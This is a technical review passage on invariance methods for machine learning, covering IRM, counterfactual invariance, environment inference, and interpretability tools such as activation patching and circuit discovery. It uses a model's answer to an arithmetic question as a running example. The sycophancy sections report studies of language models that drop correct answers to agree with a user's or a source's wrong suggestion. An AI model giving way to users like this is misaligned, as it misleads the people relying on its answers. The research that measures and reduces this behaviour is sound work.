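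The right predictor here outputs 0.8 in the direction of the shape, whatever the colour. At very large λ, IRMv1 instead produces a predictor that outputs 0.96 when shape and colour agree and 0.29 when they disagree. The true averages for these two cases are 0.95 and 0.38 in one environment, and 0.93 and 0.50 in the other. The predictor's output is therefore too high when shape and colour agree and too low when they disagree. These errors balance, so multiplying both outputs by the same number would not improve the predictor in either environment. Full IRM would rule it out, because a classifier that could adjust the two cases separately would do better.

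When the colour correlation reverses (β = 0.9), the invariant predictor has a loss of 0.18, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for the practical version of IRM. The penalty has made the network rely more on colour. Adding any number of training environments with β below 0.28 would not change this result.

The proof assumes unlimited data and perfect optimization. Real networks in the same setting did about equally badly with and without the penalty. Limited data also make a very large λ dangerous. In a related example, Kamath and colleagues shifted the probabilities by at most 0.005, as sampling error might, and only the predictor that always outputs 0 still had a penalty of exactly zero. They know of no principled way to choose a moderate λ.

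### How many environments?

The two-bit example has a single spurious feature. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyzes a model with many. Some features have a fixed relationship to the label, and d others, the environmental features, have a relationship that varies between environments. All the features are Gaussian given the label, and data are unlimited. If the input is a linear mixture of these features and Φ is also linear, IRM recovers the right predictor when there are more than d environments, barring degenerate cases. If there are d or fewer, and their average feature values are linearly independent, some predictor that uses environmental features satisfies IRM's condition and has a lower loss than the right one, so IRM will choose the wrong predictor even if the optimization is perfect.

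For example, suppose two spurious features of a multiple-choice option, say its length and its position, point to the correct answer with strengths 2 and 1 in one environment and 1 and 2 in another, with equal noise. Each feature is unstable, but their sum has a strength of 3 in both environments, so a network can use the sum and satisfy the condition. In a third environment with strengths 1 and 1, the sum drops to 2, and no other combination of the two features keeps the same non-zero strength in all three. Each new environment rules out one such combination. Coloured MNIST is an easy case because it has one spurious feature and two training environments, but nobody can count the spurious features of ordinary text.

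For nonlinear networks, even many environments may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a feature map that keeps only the stable features for inputs close to the training environments and passes on everything for all other inputs. On the training data, the resulting predictor matches the right one except on a fraction of examples that shrinks exponentially as d grows, and its penalty is just as small. In an environment far enough from all the training ones, it behaves like a predictor produced by ordinary training. If the spurious correlations also reverse strongly enough there, it is wrong more than about 97% of the time. The construction proves that IRM's objective permits such a solution, but not that training would find one.

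### Networks that fit everything

Later work has mostly tried to fix IRM's penalty. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) replaces it with a different one. On one version of Coloured MNIST, the new penalty gave a test loss of 0.29, compared with 0.47 for IRM's penalty with the same optimization method and 0.24 for an ideal predictor. On another version, the new penalty gave 0.64 and an ideal predictor 0.58, while IRM's penalty gave 0.69, the same loss a network gets by giving both labels a probability of one half.

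In *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) observe that methods descended from IRM still often fail to beat well-tuned ordinary training. They prove that if the total training loss is at most δ, the squared gradient in each environment is at most 2Lδ, where L measures how sharply the gradient can change. This is because the loss cannot fall below zero, so its slope must be small when it is already near zero. A large network that fits its training data almost perfectly therefore incurs almost no penalty, whichever features it uses. Similar environments make this easier, because one spurious feature can then fit them all.

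Their remedy is to square the gradient for each example before averaging, then either put extra weight on the environments where the result is largest or penalize its variance across environments. They report better results than other IRM variants on synthetic data and four image datasets. However, the new penalty can be non-zero even when the predictor is right, because noise in Y gives individual examples non-zero gradients. In the three-variable system, the penalty for X1 is 4 and 64 in the two environments, where the original penalty was zero.

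All of this still requires varied environments, and the evidence so far is about images. For language models, *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) defends the goal of invariance on philosophical grounds. Training on text rewards probable continuations, and a falsehood becomes probable if people repeat it often enough. Lopez-Paz proposes judging a statement by whether it still holds under relevant changes of circumstance, and sketches how to test this when a model answers rather than during training.

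### An early attempt on text

Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Language Modeling*, were among those who tried the idea on language models early on. They used DistilBERT and RoBERTa, two small models that fill in missing words, and continued their training on text from several environments. In place of a penalty they adapted a method from *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), in which environments compete:

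1. Give the model one output layer per environment, all on top of the same transformer, and average their scores to make each prediction.
2. Take a batch of text from one environment and compute the loss of the averaged prediction.
3. Update the shared transformer and that environment's own output layer, leaving the other output layers alone.
4. Move on to the next environment.

If two words go together in only one environment, that environment's layer can raise the pairing's score, but the other layers will bring the average back down on their turns. This doesn't happen to pairings that hold in every environment. In theory, training converges on an averaged classifier that is optimal for every environment at once, which is IRM's condition.

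One experiment used two training environments, clean Wikipedia articles and similar articles that included their web-page code. The models were then measured by their perplexity on clean text, which is roughly the number of equally likely words that would leave a model as uncertain as it is. DistilBERT's perplexity was 4.71 after ordinary training and 4.43 after competitive training, while RoBERTa's was 3.93 and 3.66. Another experiment swapped gendered words, such as "he" and "she", in part of the text to stop the models from making associations such as doctors with men. Ordinary training removed the most bias when there was as much swapped text as original text. Competitive training removed as much bias with a tenth as much swapped text, so a few counterexamples were enough when training kept them in a separate environment.

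The third experiment used natural environments, with 11 kinds of text for training, such as film subtitles and news, and nine others for testing. DistilBERT's perplexity fell from 31.52 to 30.32 on the unfamiliar kinds, but from 26.02 to 20.25 on the familiar ones. If the method worked only by discarding unstable relationships, it should not help most on familiar text. Averaging several output layers probably explains part of the gain. Across all the experiments, Peyrard and colleagues estimate that competitive training beats ordinary training 74% of the time, but averaging output layers without competition does so 72% of the time. In a direct comparison, competition beats plain averaging 63% of the time.

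The choice of environments also mattered. Using the 11 kinds of text as environments raised DistilBERT's average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, only from 72.12 to 72.45. Peyrard and colleagues conclude that this way of dividing the text did not suit those tasks. Dividing text into kinds such as subtitles and news also does little to show which features of a question should not affect its answer.

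## When should a change of context leave the answer alone?

Before training a model to ignore some feature of a prompt, someone has to decide that the feature should not affect the answer. This is easy to decide for a greeting but harder for a user's opinion, because the user is sometimes right.

### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D’Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define what it means for a feature to make no difference. Let Z be the attribute that should not matter, such as tone. Let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had taken the value z, with everything that Z does not affect left as it was. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

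f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

The condition applies to each text separately. If the polite version of Jake's problem gets the answer C, the rude version must get C too, and gains on other questions cannot make up for a failure on this one. The conditions in ICP and IRM are weaker because they concern distributions and averages.

A stress test checks counterfactual invariance directly by rewriting a text, for example by changing the gender of a sentence's subject to see whether a sentiment predictor's output changes. Ordinary data rarely contain both versions of a text, so Veitch and colleagues looked for a statistical pattern that counterfactual invariance produces in ordinary data and that a training penalty could enforce. The pattern depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label. Two invented examples show why.

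In the first case, the label causes the text. A customer likes or dislikes a product and then writes a review, and a model must predict the verdict from the review. Z is whether the writing is formal. Suppose older customers write more formally and are easier to please, so that 80% of formal reviewers liked the product and 40% of informal ones did. Words of praise appear in 90% of reviews by satisfied customers and 10% of the others, whatever the style. A predictor that looks only for praise is counterfactually invariant to formality, yet it gives a positive verdict on 74% of formal reviews (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) and 42% of informal ones. Penalizing that gap would push training away from a good predictor. The gap disappears within each group of customers, since the rate is 90% for both styles among satisfied customers and 10% for both among dissatisfied ones.

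In the second case, the text causes the label. Readers of two forums vote on whether an explanation is helpful. On one forum the posts are polite, and voters mark 90% of good explanations and 50% of poor ones as helpful. On the other the posts are blunt, and voters mark 70% of good explanations and 10% of poor ones as helpful. Half of the explanations on each forum are good. A predictor that detects good explanations labels 50% of posts on each forum positive, so the overall rates now match. But among the posts that readers marked as helpful, its positive rate is 64% for polite posts (0.45 / 0.70) and 88% for blunt ones (0.35 / 0.40).

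The penalty for the reviews should therefore compare predictions across styles separately for each label, while the penalty for the forums should compare them over all posts. Veitch and colleagues prove this in general, with one exception. If the text causes the label but the correlation comes from how someone selected the examples, and the attribute itself doesn't influence the label, the penalty should again compare predictions within each label. In their experiments, a penalty that did not fit the causal structure backfired.

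Even the right penalty enforces only a necessary condition for answers not to depend on tone. For example, in a yes-or-no task where half of the correct answers are yes, a predictor could be always right on polite prompts and always wrong on rude ones. It would output "yes" half of the time in either tone, so a comparison over all examples would show no difference, even though changing the tone flips every answer.

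Researchers who write their own prompts can add a polite or rude opening to each question at random. Tone is then independent of both the question and its answer, so a counterfactually invariant predictor satisfies both conditions. These researchers also have both versions of every question, so they can compare the answers directly. They still have to decide which attributes belong in Z.

### When an opinion is evidence

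A user who suggests an answer may know something about the question. If so, the correct answer helped cause the suggestion, so the suggestion is evidence about what the correct answer is.

Suppose a model gives options A to D the probabilities 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the user names B. The user is right with probability r and otherwise picks evenly among the three wrong options. If B is correct, the user names it with probability r. If another option is correct, the user names B with probability (1 − r)/3. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each option by the chance that the user would name B if that option were correct, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

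P(B | user names B) = 0.2r / [0.2r + 0.8(1 − r)/3]

| How often the user is right (r) | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

At r = 0.25, the user does no better than a random guess, so their support for B should change nothing. Below 0.25, it counts against B. Above r = 0.5, B becomes more probable than A. At r = 0.7, B has a probability of 0.64, so a model that kept answering A would be wrong more often than one that switched to B.

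In this setup, the user's remark always multiplies the odds of B against A by 3r/(1 − r), which is 7 when r = 0.7, but its effect on the answer depends on the model's starting probabilities. If the model gives A a probability of 0.997 and each other option 0.001, the remark raises B only to about 0.007. When a model can solve a problem itself, as it can with Jake's, a remark from a fairly reliable user should shift the log-odds without changing the answer.

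The pattern of people's mistakes matters too. In Jake's problem, one wrong answer is an easy mistake to make. If everyone who gets a question wrong names B, then at r = 0.7 the probability of B rises only to 0.37, and A is still more likely, at 0.47.

Tone is therefore irrelevant only if it carries no information about r. Suppose users who write "I am certain" are right 70% of the time and users who write "I could be mistaken" are right 40% of the time. B should then get 0.64 in the first case and 0.33 in the second, so the best answer changes with the phrasing. If both groups are right equally often, the phrasing should make no difference. When the user offers no opinion, there is no r, and the answer to Jake's problem should be the same in any tone.

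Some groups of users also have more reliable opinions than others. If r is 0.4 among students and 0.9 among engineers, the relationship between opinion and truth differs between the groups, so an invariance method that treats them as environments would tend to discard opinions. That protects against a future group whose opinions are worse, but it also loses useful evidence from the engineers. If the prompt shows which group the user belongs to, a model could do better by using the opinion and the group together.

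### Sycophancy as faulty updating

Shapira and colleagues argue that models treat a user's opinion as evidence, and that sycophancy is giving it too much weight. They tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, called Terra and Luna, on MMLU-Pro questions that the models had answered correctly. They added a sentence to each question endorsing the wrong option that another model, Llama-3.3-70B, had scored as most plausible. They kept that option fixed and varied who or what endorsed it.

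The models followed an unsupported opinion somewhat more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, such as a friend. They followed a credible source, such as a professor or a textbook, far more often than either. When the prompt gave a source's past accuracy as 20%, 50% or 90%, they adopted its answer more often as the stated accuracy rose. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's option.

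Another experiment tested whether models agree with a user in order to please the person reading. Some prompts said that the user would see the answer and could respond, while others said that only a private grader would see it. The user's opinion had about the same effect on the answers either way, although separate checks showed that the models could distinguish the two cases. This is evidence against the idea that the models were trying to please a particular reader, but training on human approval could still have created the habit.

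Models that adopted fewer of users' suggestions also adopted fewer from credible sources. Claude Opus 5 adopted only 21% of users' suggestions and 27% of those from credible sources, although half of the suggestions were correct. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%, respectively. Instructions and other measures meant to reduce sycophancy also made models follow credible sources less often. The two reductions had a correlation of 0.87 in the four models above and 0.90 in two smaller ones.

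Shapira and colleagues then looked for a shared mechanism inside the two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Using only examples of sycophancy, they picked 1,000 of each model's billions of weights and set them to zero. On new questions with the same kinds of cue, Llama gave in to the user 37.5% of the time, down from 57.4%, while zeroing 1,000 random weights of similar size made no difference. But both models also became less responsive to good advice. When a reliable source suggested the correct answer to a question that Llama had got wrong, the log-odds of that answer rose by 6.14 before the change and by 2.86 after it. For Qwen, the increases were 24.86 and 18.72. General abilities stayed largely intact in both models.

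The mechanisms overlap only in part. When the researchers selected weights again using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 matched the first set, whereas repeated selections for sycophancy shared 70–85%. The evidence from weights covers only small models. The larger models had to reply with a single letter, so the behavioural results may not carry over to models that reason in writing first.

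If this account is right, "I believe the answer is (B)" is a poor candidate for Z. Training a model to give the same answer with and without the remark amounts to assuming that every user guesses at random. That may suit a tutor whose students want an independent check, but it is a decision about how much to trust people. Shapira and colleagues leave the correct amount of trust open. They judge an update by the support available when the model answers, not by whether the answer turns out to be right, which can't be known at that point. A more defensible invariance would be that opinions with equal support move the answer equally, however the user words them.

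### Building environments from prompts

The cleanest comparisons use pairs of environments that differ in one attribute. "I believe the answer is (B)" and "A professor who teaches this subject says the answer is (B)" name the same option and differ mainly in the source. Comparing either of them with a prompt that has no cue changes two things, because the cue adds both an opinion and text. Even nonsense text changes some answers, so the comparison needs a third prompt, with a remark of similar length in the same place that favours no option. Other pairs can vary the language of the question or the demographic group that the prompt mentions.

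Each cue also needs several wordings, or a method may detect the wording instead of the opinion. Shapira and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple predictor that reads a model's activations, to recognize sycophantic answers to prompts such as "I believe the answer is (B)". It was over 99% accurate on close paraphrases but only 51% accurate, about chance, when the user instead objected after the model had answered. The probe still tended to score sycophantic answers higher than others, so some of the signal transferred even though the cutoff for classifying an answer as sycophantic did not.

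The position of a cue also matters, because only a remark before the question can change the vectors at the question's tokens. A challenge after the model has answered also differs from a suggestion in the first message. For the same question and the same wrong suggestion, adoption in the two cases had a correlation of only 0.49. Shapira and colleagues also swapped the order in which the user and the other source spoke, and which wrong option each backed, so that neither order nor option letter could explain the results.

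Finally, the designer must choose how often the cue is right. If the user is wrong in every training prompt, r is zero and the remark is excellent evidence against the option it names. A model can then lower its training loss by ruling out whatever the user suggests, but this strategy fails whenever a user is right. If the suggested option is chosen at random, the remark carries no information about the answer. If r varies between environments, as the reliability of colour does in Coloured MNIST, the information is unstable.

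Lopez-Paz suggests letting a language model propose its own environments by asking which perspectives or irrelevant factors could change its answer. For a medical question, the model might answer as a rheumatologist, a hematologist and an endocrinologist, then keep what the answers have in common. He acknowledges that nobody can say in advance which changes of perspective are admissible, and that requiring agreement across too many can leave an answer with no content. A single model's perspectives are also not independent. If the training text repeats a falsehood, the model may repeat it from every perspective, so comparing the answers can reveal effects of framing but not errors that all the framings share.

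### Finding environments in existing data

Hand-built environments cover only the cues that someone thought of. Existing prompt collections may contain other cues, and several methods sort examples into environments automatically to find them.

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, introduced a method known as EIIL, which turns IRM's penalty around:

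1. Train a reference model in the ordinary way.
2. Keep it fixed and search for the division of the examples into two environments that makes its IRM penalty as large as possible.
3. Train a new model on those environments with an invariance method.

If the reference model relies entirely on a spurious feature, the split that most violates invariance puts examples where that feature agrees with the label in one environment and the rest in the other. For a model that always copies the user's answer, this would separate prompts where the user is right from prompts where the user is wrong. On Coloured MNIST, where the reference model relies on colour, the classifier trained with EIIL was better than the one trained with IRM on the original environments.

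Such a division uses the label, so ICP's guarantee does not cover it. This does no harm in Coloured MNIST because the colour is equally likely to match the label for every digit. In real data, it could make a good feature look unstable.

More fundamentally, the method assumes that whatever the reference model relies on is spurious. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that it is impossible to determine whether this is true from data without environment labels. Their example has a label and two features, shape and colour. In one version, as in Coloured MNIST, shape matches the label 75% of the time in both environments, while colour matches it 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. In a second version, colour matches the label 85% of the time in both, while shape matches it 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. No method can identify the stable feature once the two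 environments are pooled equally, because both versions then give the same data: both features match the label in 63.75% of examples, only shape in 11.25%, only colour in 21.25% and neither in 3.75%.

Lin and colleagues built image datasets of both kinds and tested models on them in a new environment where the unstable feature matched the label only 10% of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

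| Method | Shape is stable | Colour is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| IRM, with the true environments | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| EIIL, with inferred environments | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| Ordinary training on the stable feature alone | 72.1 | 85.0 |

EIIL does as well as IRM when colour is spurious but fails when colour is the feature to keep. Lin and colleagues prove that the ambiguity is general, and propose inferring environments from additional information, such as when or where each example was collected. For prompts, this information might be the date or source website.

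Earlier methods of this type also had a practical problem. Many of them sort examples by whether a first network gets them wrong, so they have to stop training that network before it memorizes the exceptions. On Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which most birds appear against a matching background of land or water, one such method led to 79% accuracy on the worst group with perfectly timed stopping and 68% without it. Finding when to stop required examples that people had already sorted into environments.

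Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, avoid this with two networks, each trained on a random half of the data. Each network also predicts the labels of the half it does not train on. If its prediction for such an example is wrong and confident, the procedure may replace the label with the prediction, so that the other network learns the mistake. With n classes and a confidence of p, the chance of a replacement is

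(p − 1/n) · n/(n − 1)

For two classes, this is 0 at confidence 0.5 and 0.8 at confidence 0.9. The mistakes reinforce each other until both networks rely heavily on whatever feature is easiest to learn. The second environment then consists of every example whose original label at least one network gets wrong.

On Waterbirds, worst-group training reached 88.1% accuracy on the worst group with XRM's environments, 86.5% with human ones and 67.3% with none. On MultiNLI, the sentence pairs in which "never" suggests contradiction, the figures were 72.1%, 73.4% and 68.6%. The results are less reliable with other training methods. On a set of online comments, one method that balances the groups by discarding examples scored 44.6% with XRM's environments and 65.4% with none.

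XRM needs no human environment labels, but it assumes that the features a network learns most easily are the spurious ones. Lin and colleagues' theorem applies to it too. If users in some collection of prompts are usually right for good reason, their suggestions are easy to learn, and XRM may treat them as a bias to remove. The second environment could also fill with questions that are merely difficult. Automatic sorting is therefore more useful for suggesting cues for a person to check than for deciding what a model should ignore.

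### Catching a model that ignores too much

A model that ignores everything after the question would be invariant to opinions users add there, but it would also miss corrections. If the user adds "Sorry, Jake spent $10, not $5", the correct answer changes from C to D. A test of invariance therefore also needs controls, which are edits that should change the model's answer. These must resemble the edits the model learned to ignore. Changing the amount inside the question also makes D correct, but a model that ignores later remarks would still pass that test.

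Dong and Qin (2026), in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, measured how much the choice of control matters. They worked with networks trained to solve a problem about graphs, not with language models, because mathematics can then certify whether an edit changes the answer. The task is to find a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of roads that connects every town on a map. Suppose the road from A to B costs 2, the road from B to C costs 1 and the road from A to C costs 3. The cheapest network uses AB and BC. Three kinds of edit are possible:

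- Attach new towns to the map by a single road. No loop can pass through that road, so the choice among the old roads provably stays the same.
- Attach new towns by two roads, creating a loop. If towns D and E have a cheap road between them, and cheap roads join D to A and E to B, then AB becomes the most expensive road in the loop and drops out.
- Attach nothing, but cut the cost of AC from 3 to 1.5. AC then replaces AB.

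Dong and Qin trained a transformer on maps with 16 towns. Some versions also learned from maps with a harmless single-road attachment, either as extra examples with correct answers or through a penalty for changing the original predictions or internal representations. The table gives average percentages for 16-town maps with 16-town attachments. The first column of figures shows how often the model changed an answer that should have stayed the same. The other two show how often it responded to an edit that did change the answer.

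| Training | Wrongly changed | Response to two-road attachment | Response to cheaper road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.91 | 97.6 | 99.5 |
| Extra examples | 0.94 | 76.9 | 99.6 |
| Extra examples and a strong penalty on predictions | 0.56 | 68.9 | 99.5 |
| Strong penalty on predictions only | 0.52 | 66.0 | 99.5 |
| Strong penalty on representations | 0.91 | 69.4 | 99.5 |

After invariance training, the models were much less responsive to attachments that mattered. Every attachment in that training was harmless, so the models could do well by ignoring attachments in general. Someone who used the cheaper road as the only control would miss this problem. Accuracy on unedited maps stayed essentially the same throughout, and a combined score for ignoring harmless attachments and responding correctly to the cheaper road rose from 97.0% to 98.9%.

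This loss is not inherent to the task. Dong and Qin ran the ordinary model separately on each block of the map, meaning a part that stays connected if any one town is removed. This eliminated every change that should not have occurred and left the response to two-road attachments at 98.1%. The method works because mathematicians know exactly which parts of a map can affect each other, but nobody has such a rule for conversations.

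The two answer-changing edits also differ in other ways, such as the low cost of the connecting roads, so the experiment doesn't isolate why only one of them revealed the loss. Dong and Qin suggest training on answer-changing attachments alongside the harmless ones, but did not test this. A separate test is needed to find out whether language models lose the use of correct cues in the same way. Arithmetic problems such as Jake's would suit that test, since a short program can recompute the right answer after every edit.

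## How do interventions show what a part of a model computes?

An invariance test may find an activation inside a model that tracks the correct answer in every environment, but the model may not use that activation. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a thought experiment in *Parasite Features*. They imagine a language model with an added neuron that outputs −1 when a sentence has a masculine subject and +1 when it has a feminine one. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it doesn't affect the model's behavior, but a probe could still read the subject's gender from it perfectly. Real models also contain directions that separate inputs by a feature the model doesn't use for the task at hand. To find out whether a model uses an activation, researchers have to change the activation and see what happens to the output.

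### Activation patching

Setting an activation to zero is a crude change, because it removes everything the activation carries at once. Activation patching replaces it with the value from a run on a different prompt. For Jake's problem, we can patch attention heads as follows:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save each head's output at the last token.
2. Run it on the cued prompt, with "I believe the answer is (B)" added, and record the scores for C and B.
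3. Run the cued prompt again, but overwrite one head's output at the last token with the saved value. Later layers then work from the altered residual stream.
4. Repeat step 3 for every other head.

Let Δ be the log-odds between the two answers (C's score minus B's). The normalised logit difference of a patch is

(Δ_patched − Δ_cued) / (Δ_clean − Δ_cued)

The normalised logit difference is 0 if the patch recovers nothing and 1 if it fully restores the log-odds. Suppose Δ is 4 on the clean prompt and −2 on the cued one. If patching one head raises Δ to 1, the normalised logit difference is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, and the model answers C again. If patching another head raises Δ to only −1.4, the normalised difference is 0.1. The model still answers B, but the head had a small effect that a count of correct answers would miss. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*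 uses this measure to locate the heads that carry a user's opinion.

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer log-odds to probabilities because components add to the residual stream, and their effects on the scores roughly add up too. With only two possible answers, adding 2 to the log-odds raises the probability of C from 27% to 73% if they start at −1, but only from 98.2% to 99.8% if they start at 4. Log-odds can also mislead, because a patch that merely damages the model, making C and B equally likely, gives Δ = 0 and an apparent recovery of 0.33. Looking at the score for each letter separately would help expose this.

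Patching can detect only what differs between the two prompts. A remark after the question leaves the vectors at the question's tokens unchanged, so copying one of them from one prompt to the other has no effect, even though the model may do essential arithmetic there. Comparing clean and cued prompts traces the user's opinion through the model but can miss the reasoning we want to protect. To find the arithmetic, we need two prompts in the same tone with different amounts, such as $5 and $10.

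The direction of the patch matters too. Suppose two heads both carry the user's opinion:

| Arrangement | Clean value of one head into the cued run | Cued value of one head into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough to produce B | Still B | Changes to B |
| B requires both heads | Returns to C | Still C |

Patching clean values into the cued run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the clean answer. Patching cued values into the clean run tests whether the clean values are necessary to maintain it. When two heads affect the answer, patching one at a time in only one direction could miss both. Some models have backup heads, which become active when researchers disable the usual one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case where the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the original head appeared less than a third as important as it was.

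Results also depend on how researchers construct the second prompt. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) studied factual recall in GPT-2 XL, using prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". They either added random noise to the vectors for the landmark's name or replaced it with another landmark. The most important layers appeared two to five times as important with noise as with replacement. In a smaller model, noise made a helpful head look harmful, apparently because it disrupted that head's attention. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement because it gives the model an ordinary prompt.

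### Checking a hypothesis about the computation

Patching a head can show that it matters without showing what it computes. Causal abstraction starts from a hypothesis about the computation, written as a small causal model. For Jake's problem, it might be:

M = money left + money spent

T = M × 2, because he gave away half

Answer = the letter of the option that equals T

Here M is $15, T is $30 and the answer is C. The hypothesis also needs an alignment, which is a mapping from each variable to its location in the network. Suppose we think M is in the residual stream at a certain layer and token.

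To test this, we use a second question, in which Jake gives away three quarters of his money, spends $10 and has $10 left. Now M is $20, T is $80, and the correct option is, say, A. We run the network on this question, copy the vector that supposedly holds M and insert it into a run on the original question. In the causal model, the same swap changes M to $20, T to $40 and the answer to D, which is not the correct option for either question. If the network also outputs D, that is evidence that the vector holds the intermediate amount. If it outputs A, the vector may just hold the letter of the second question's answer.

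Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention and repeat it for many pairs of questions. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs for which the network's output after the swap matches the causal model's:

IIA = (number of matching outputs) / (number of pairs tested)

The choice of pairs affects this figure. If both questions have the same M, the swap should not change the answer, so even a vector that the network ignores will pass. A useful test therefore needs many pairs where the swap should change the answer. The same interventions can also be used to train a network towards a chosen causal model.

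### When a variable is spread over many numbers

A network may spread M across several neurons or heads. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a direction, or a subspace of several directions, that holds M. It keeps the network's weights fixed and learns a rotation of the activation vector that separates M's coordinates from the rest. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation until swapping M's coordinates makes the network's outputs match the causal model's predictions.

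If the rows of the matrix Q are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, the swap is

h_new = (I − QᵀQ) h_base + QᵀQ h_source

The first term keeps the part of the original run's vector outside the subspace, and the second adds the part of the other run's vector inside it. In an invented example with two-number vectors, M lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The original vector (1, 2) has the value 2.2 along this direction, and the source vector (4, 1) has 3.2. The swap gives (1.6, 2.8), which has the source's value of 3.2 along this direction and keeps the original's value of 0.4 along the perpendicular direction. Copying only the first or only the second number from the source vector would have changed the values along both directions.

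*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced DAS, reports perfect alignments in two experiments. One network judged whether objects were equal, and the other judged whether one word's meaning entailed another's. But the supposed entailment variable turned out to consist of representations of the individual words. A subspace can therefore pass the test and still have a finer structure that the causal model leaves out. The original method also required researchers to choose the size of the subspace by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns the size too, and applies it to the language model Alpaca.

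### Finding a circuit from its edges

Causal abstraction needs a hypothesis at the start. Circuit discovery instead begins with a set of prompts and searches for the parts of the model that matter. It treats the model as a graph, with heads and feed-forward networks as nodes. An edge from u to v stands for the direct effect of u's output on v's input. Patching every edge in turn would require a separate run for each. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

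score(u → v) = (u's output on the other prompt − u's output on this prompt) · (gradient of m with respect to v's input)

Here m is the log-odds between the correct answer and the other prompt's answer. If u outputs a single number that falls from 3 to 1, and the gradient is 0.5, the estimated effect on m is −1. This estimate assumes that m changes linearly with u's output. EAP-IG refines it by averaging gradients at several points between the two prompts, which makes the estimate more reliable when the change is not linear.

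Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the usual next steps. Researchers average each edge's score over the data set, then keep the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target faithfulness, generally at least 80%. Faithfulness is

f = [m(circuit) − m(empty)] / [m(full model) − m(empty)]

m(circuit) is measured with every component outside the circuit taking its value from the other prompt, and m(empty) with every component in the model doing so. For example, if m is 4 for the full model, −2 for the empty circuit and 3.1 for the circuit, faithfulness is (3.1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 5.1 / 6 = 0.85. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the omitted components were working against the correct answer.

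A faithful circuit may still combine several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with two tasks, addition and entity binding (recalling which object is in which box). They kept the top 5% of edges each time.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |
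| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |

The addition circuit is useless for entity binding, and the binding circuit is of little use for addition. The mixed circuit is faithful to both tasks because it contains parts of both circuits. Of its edges, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the binding circuit and 2% in neither. Similarly, a circuit found on a mixture of polite and rude prompts could score well in both tones even if the model handled each tone differently, so pooling the prompts would hide the difference we are looking for.

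### Many explanations can pass

Even when a model has one task and one kind of prompt, more than one explanation may pass the tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so it could be checked exhaustively. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates, for a total of more than 45,000. They also tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 alignments with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm.

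When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but no network in the experiment that varied width had just one circuit interpretation. Choosing the smallest circuit did not narrow the interpretations to one either. These are toy networks, and large language models may behave differently, but the researchers argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear with scale has to show why.

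The ambiguity comes partly from parallel pathways. If pathways A and B can each produce the answer, a circuit with only A and a circuit with only B are both faithful. ICP has the same difficulty with causes that can substitute for each other. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that adding interventions on single components resolves this case. Researchers' choices also create ambiguity. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven defensible choices in a circuit analysis and finds that the resulting circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

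DAS has a further problem if the alignment can be any reversible function, not just a rotation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, such functions can align any algorithm with any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that different prompts always give different activation vectors and that some activation vector can produce each possible output. A flexible enough alignment function can then do the arithmetic itself. It can recover the whole prompt from the vector, work out M and select a vector that makes the network output the predicted answer.

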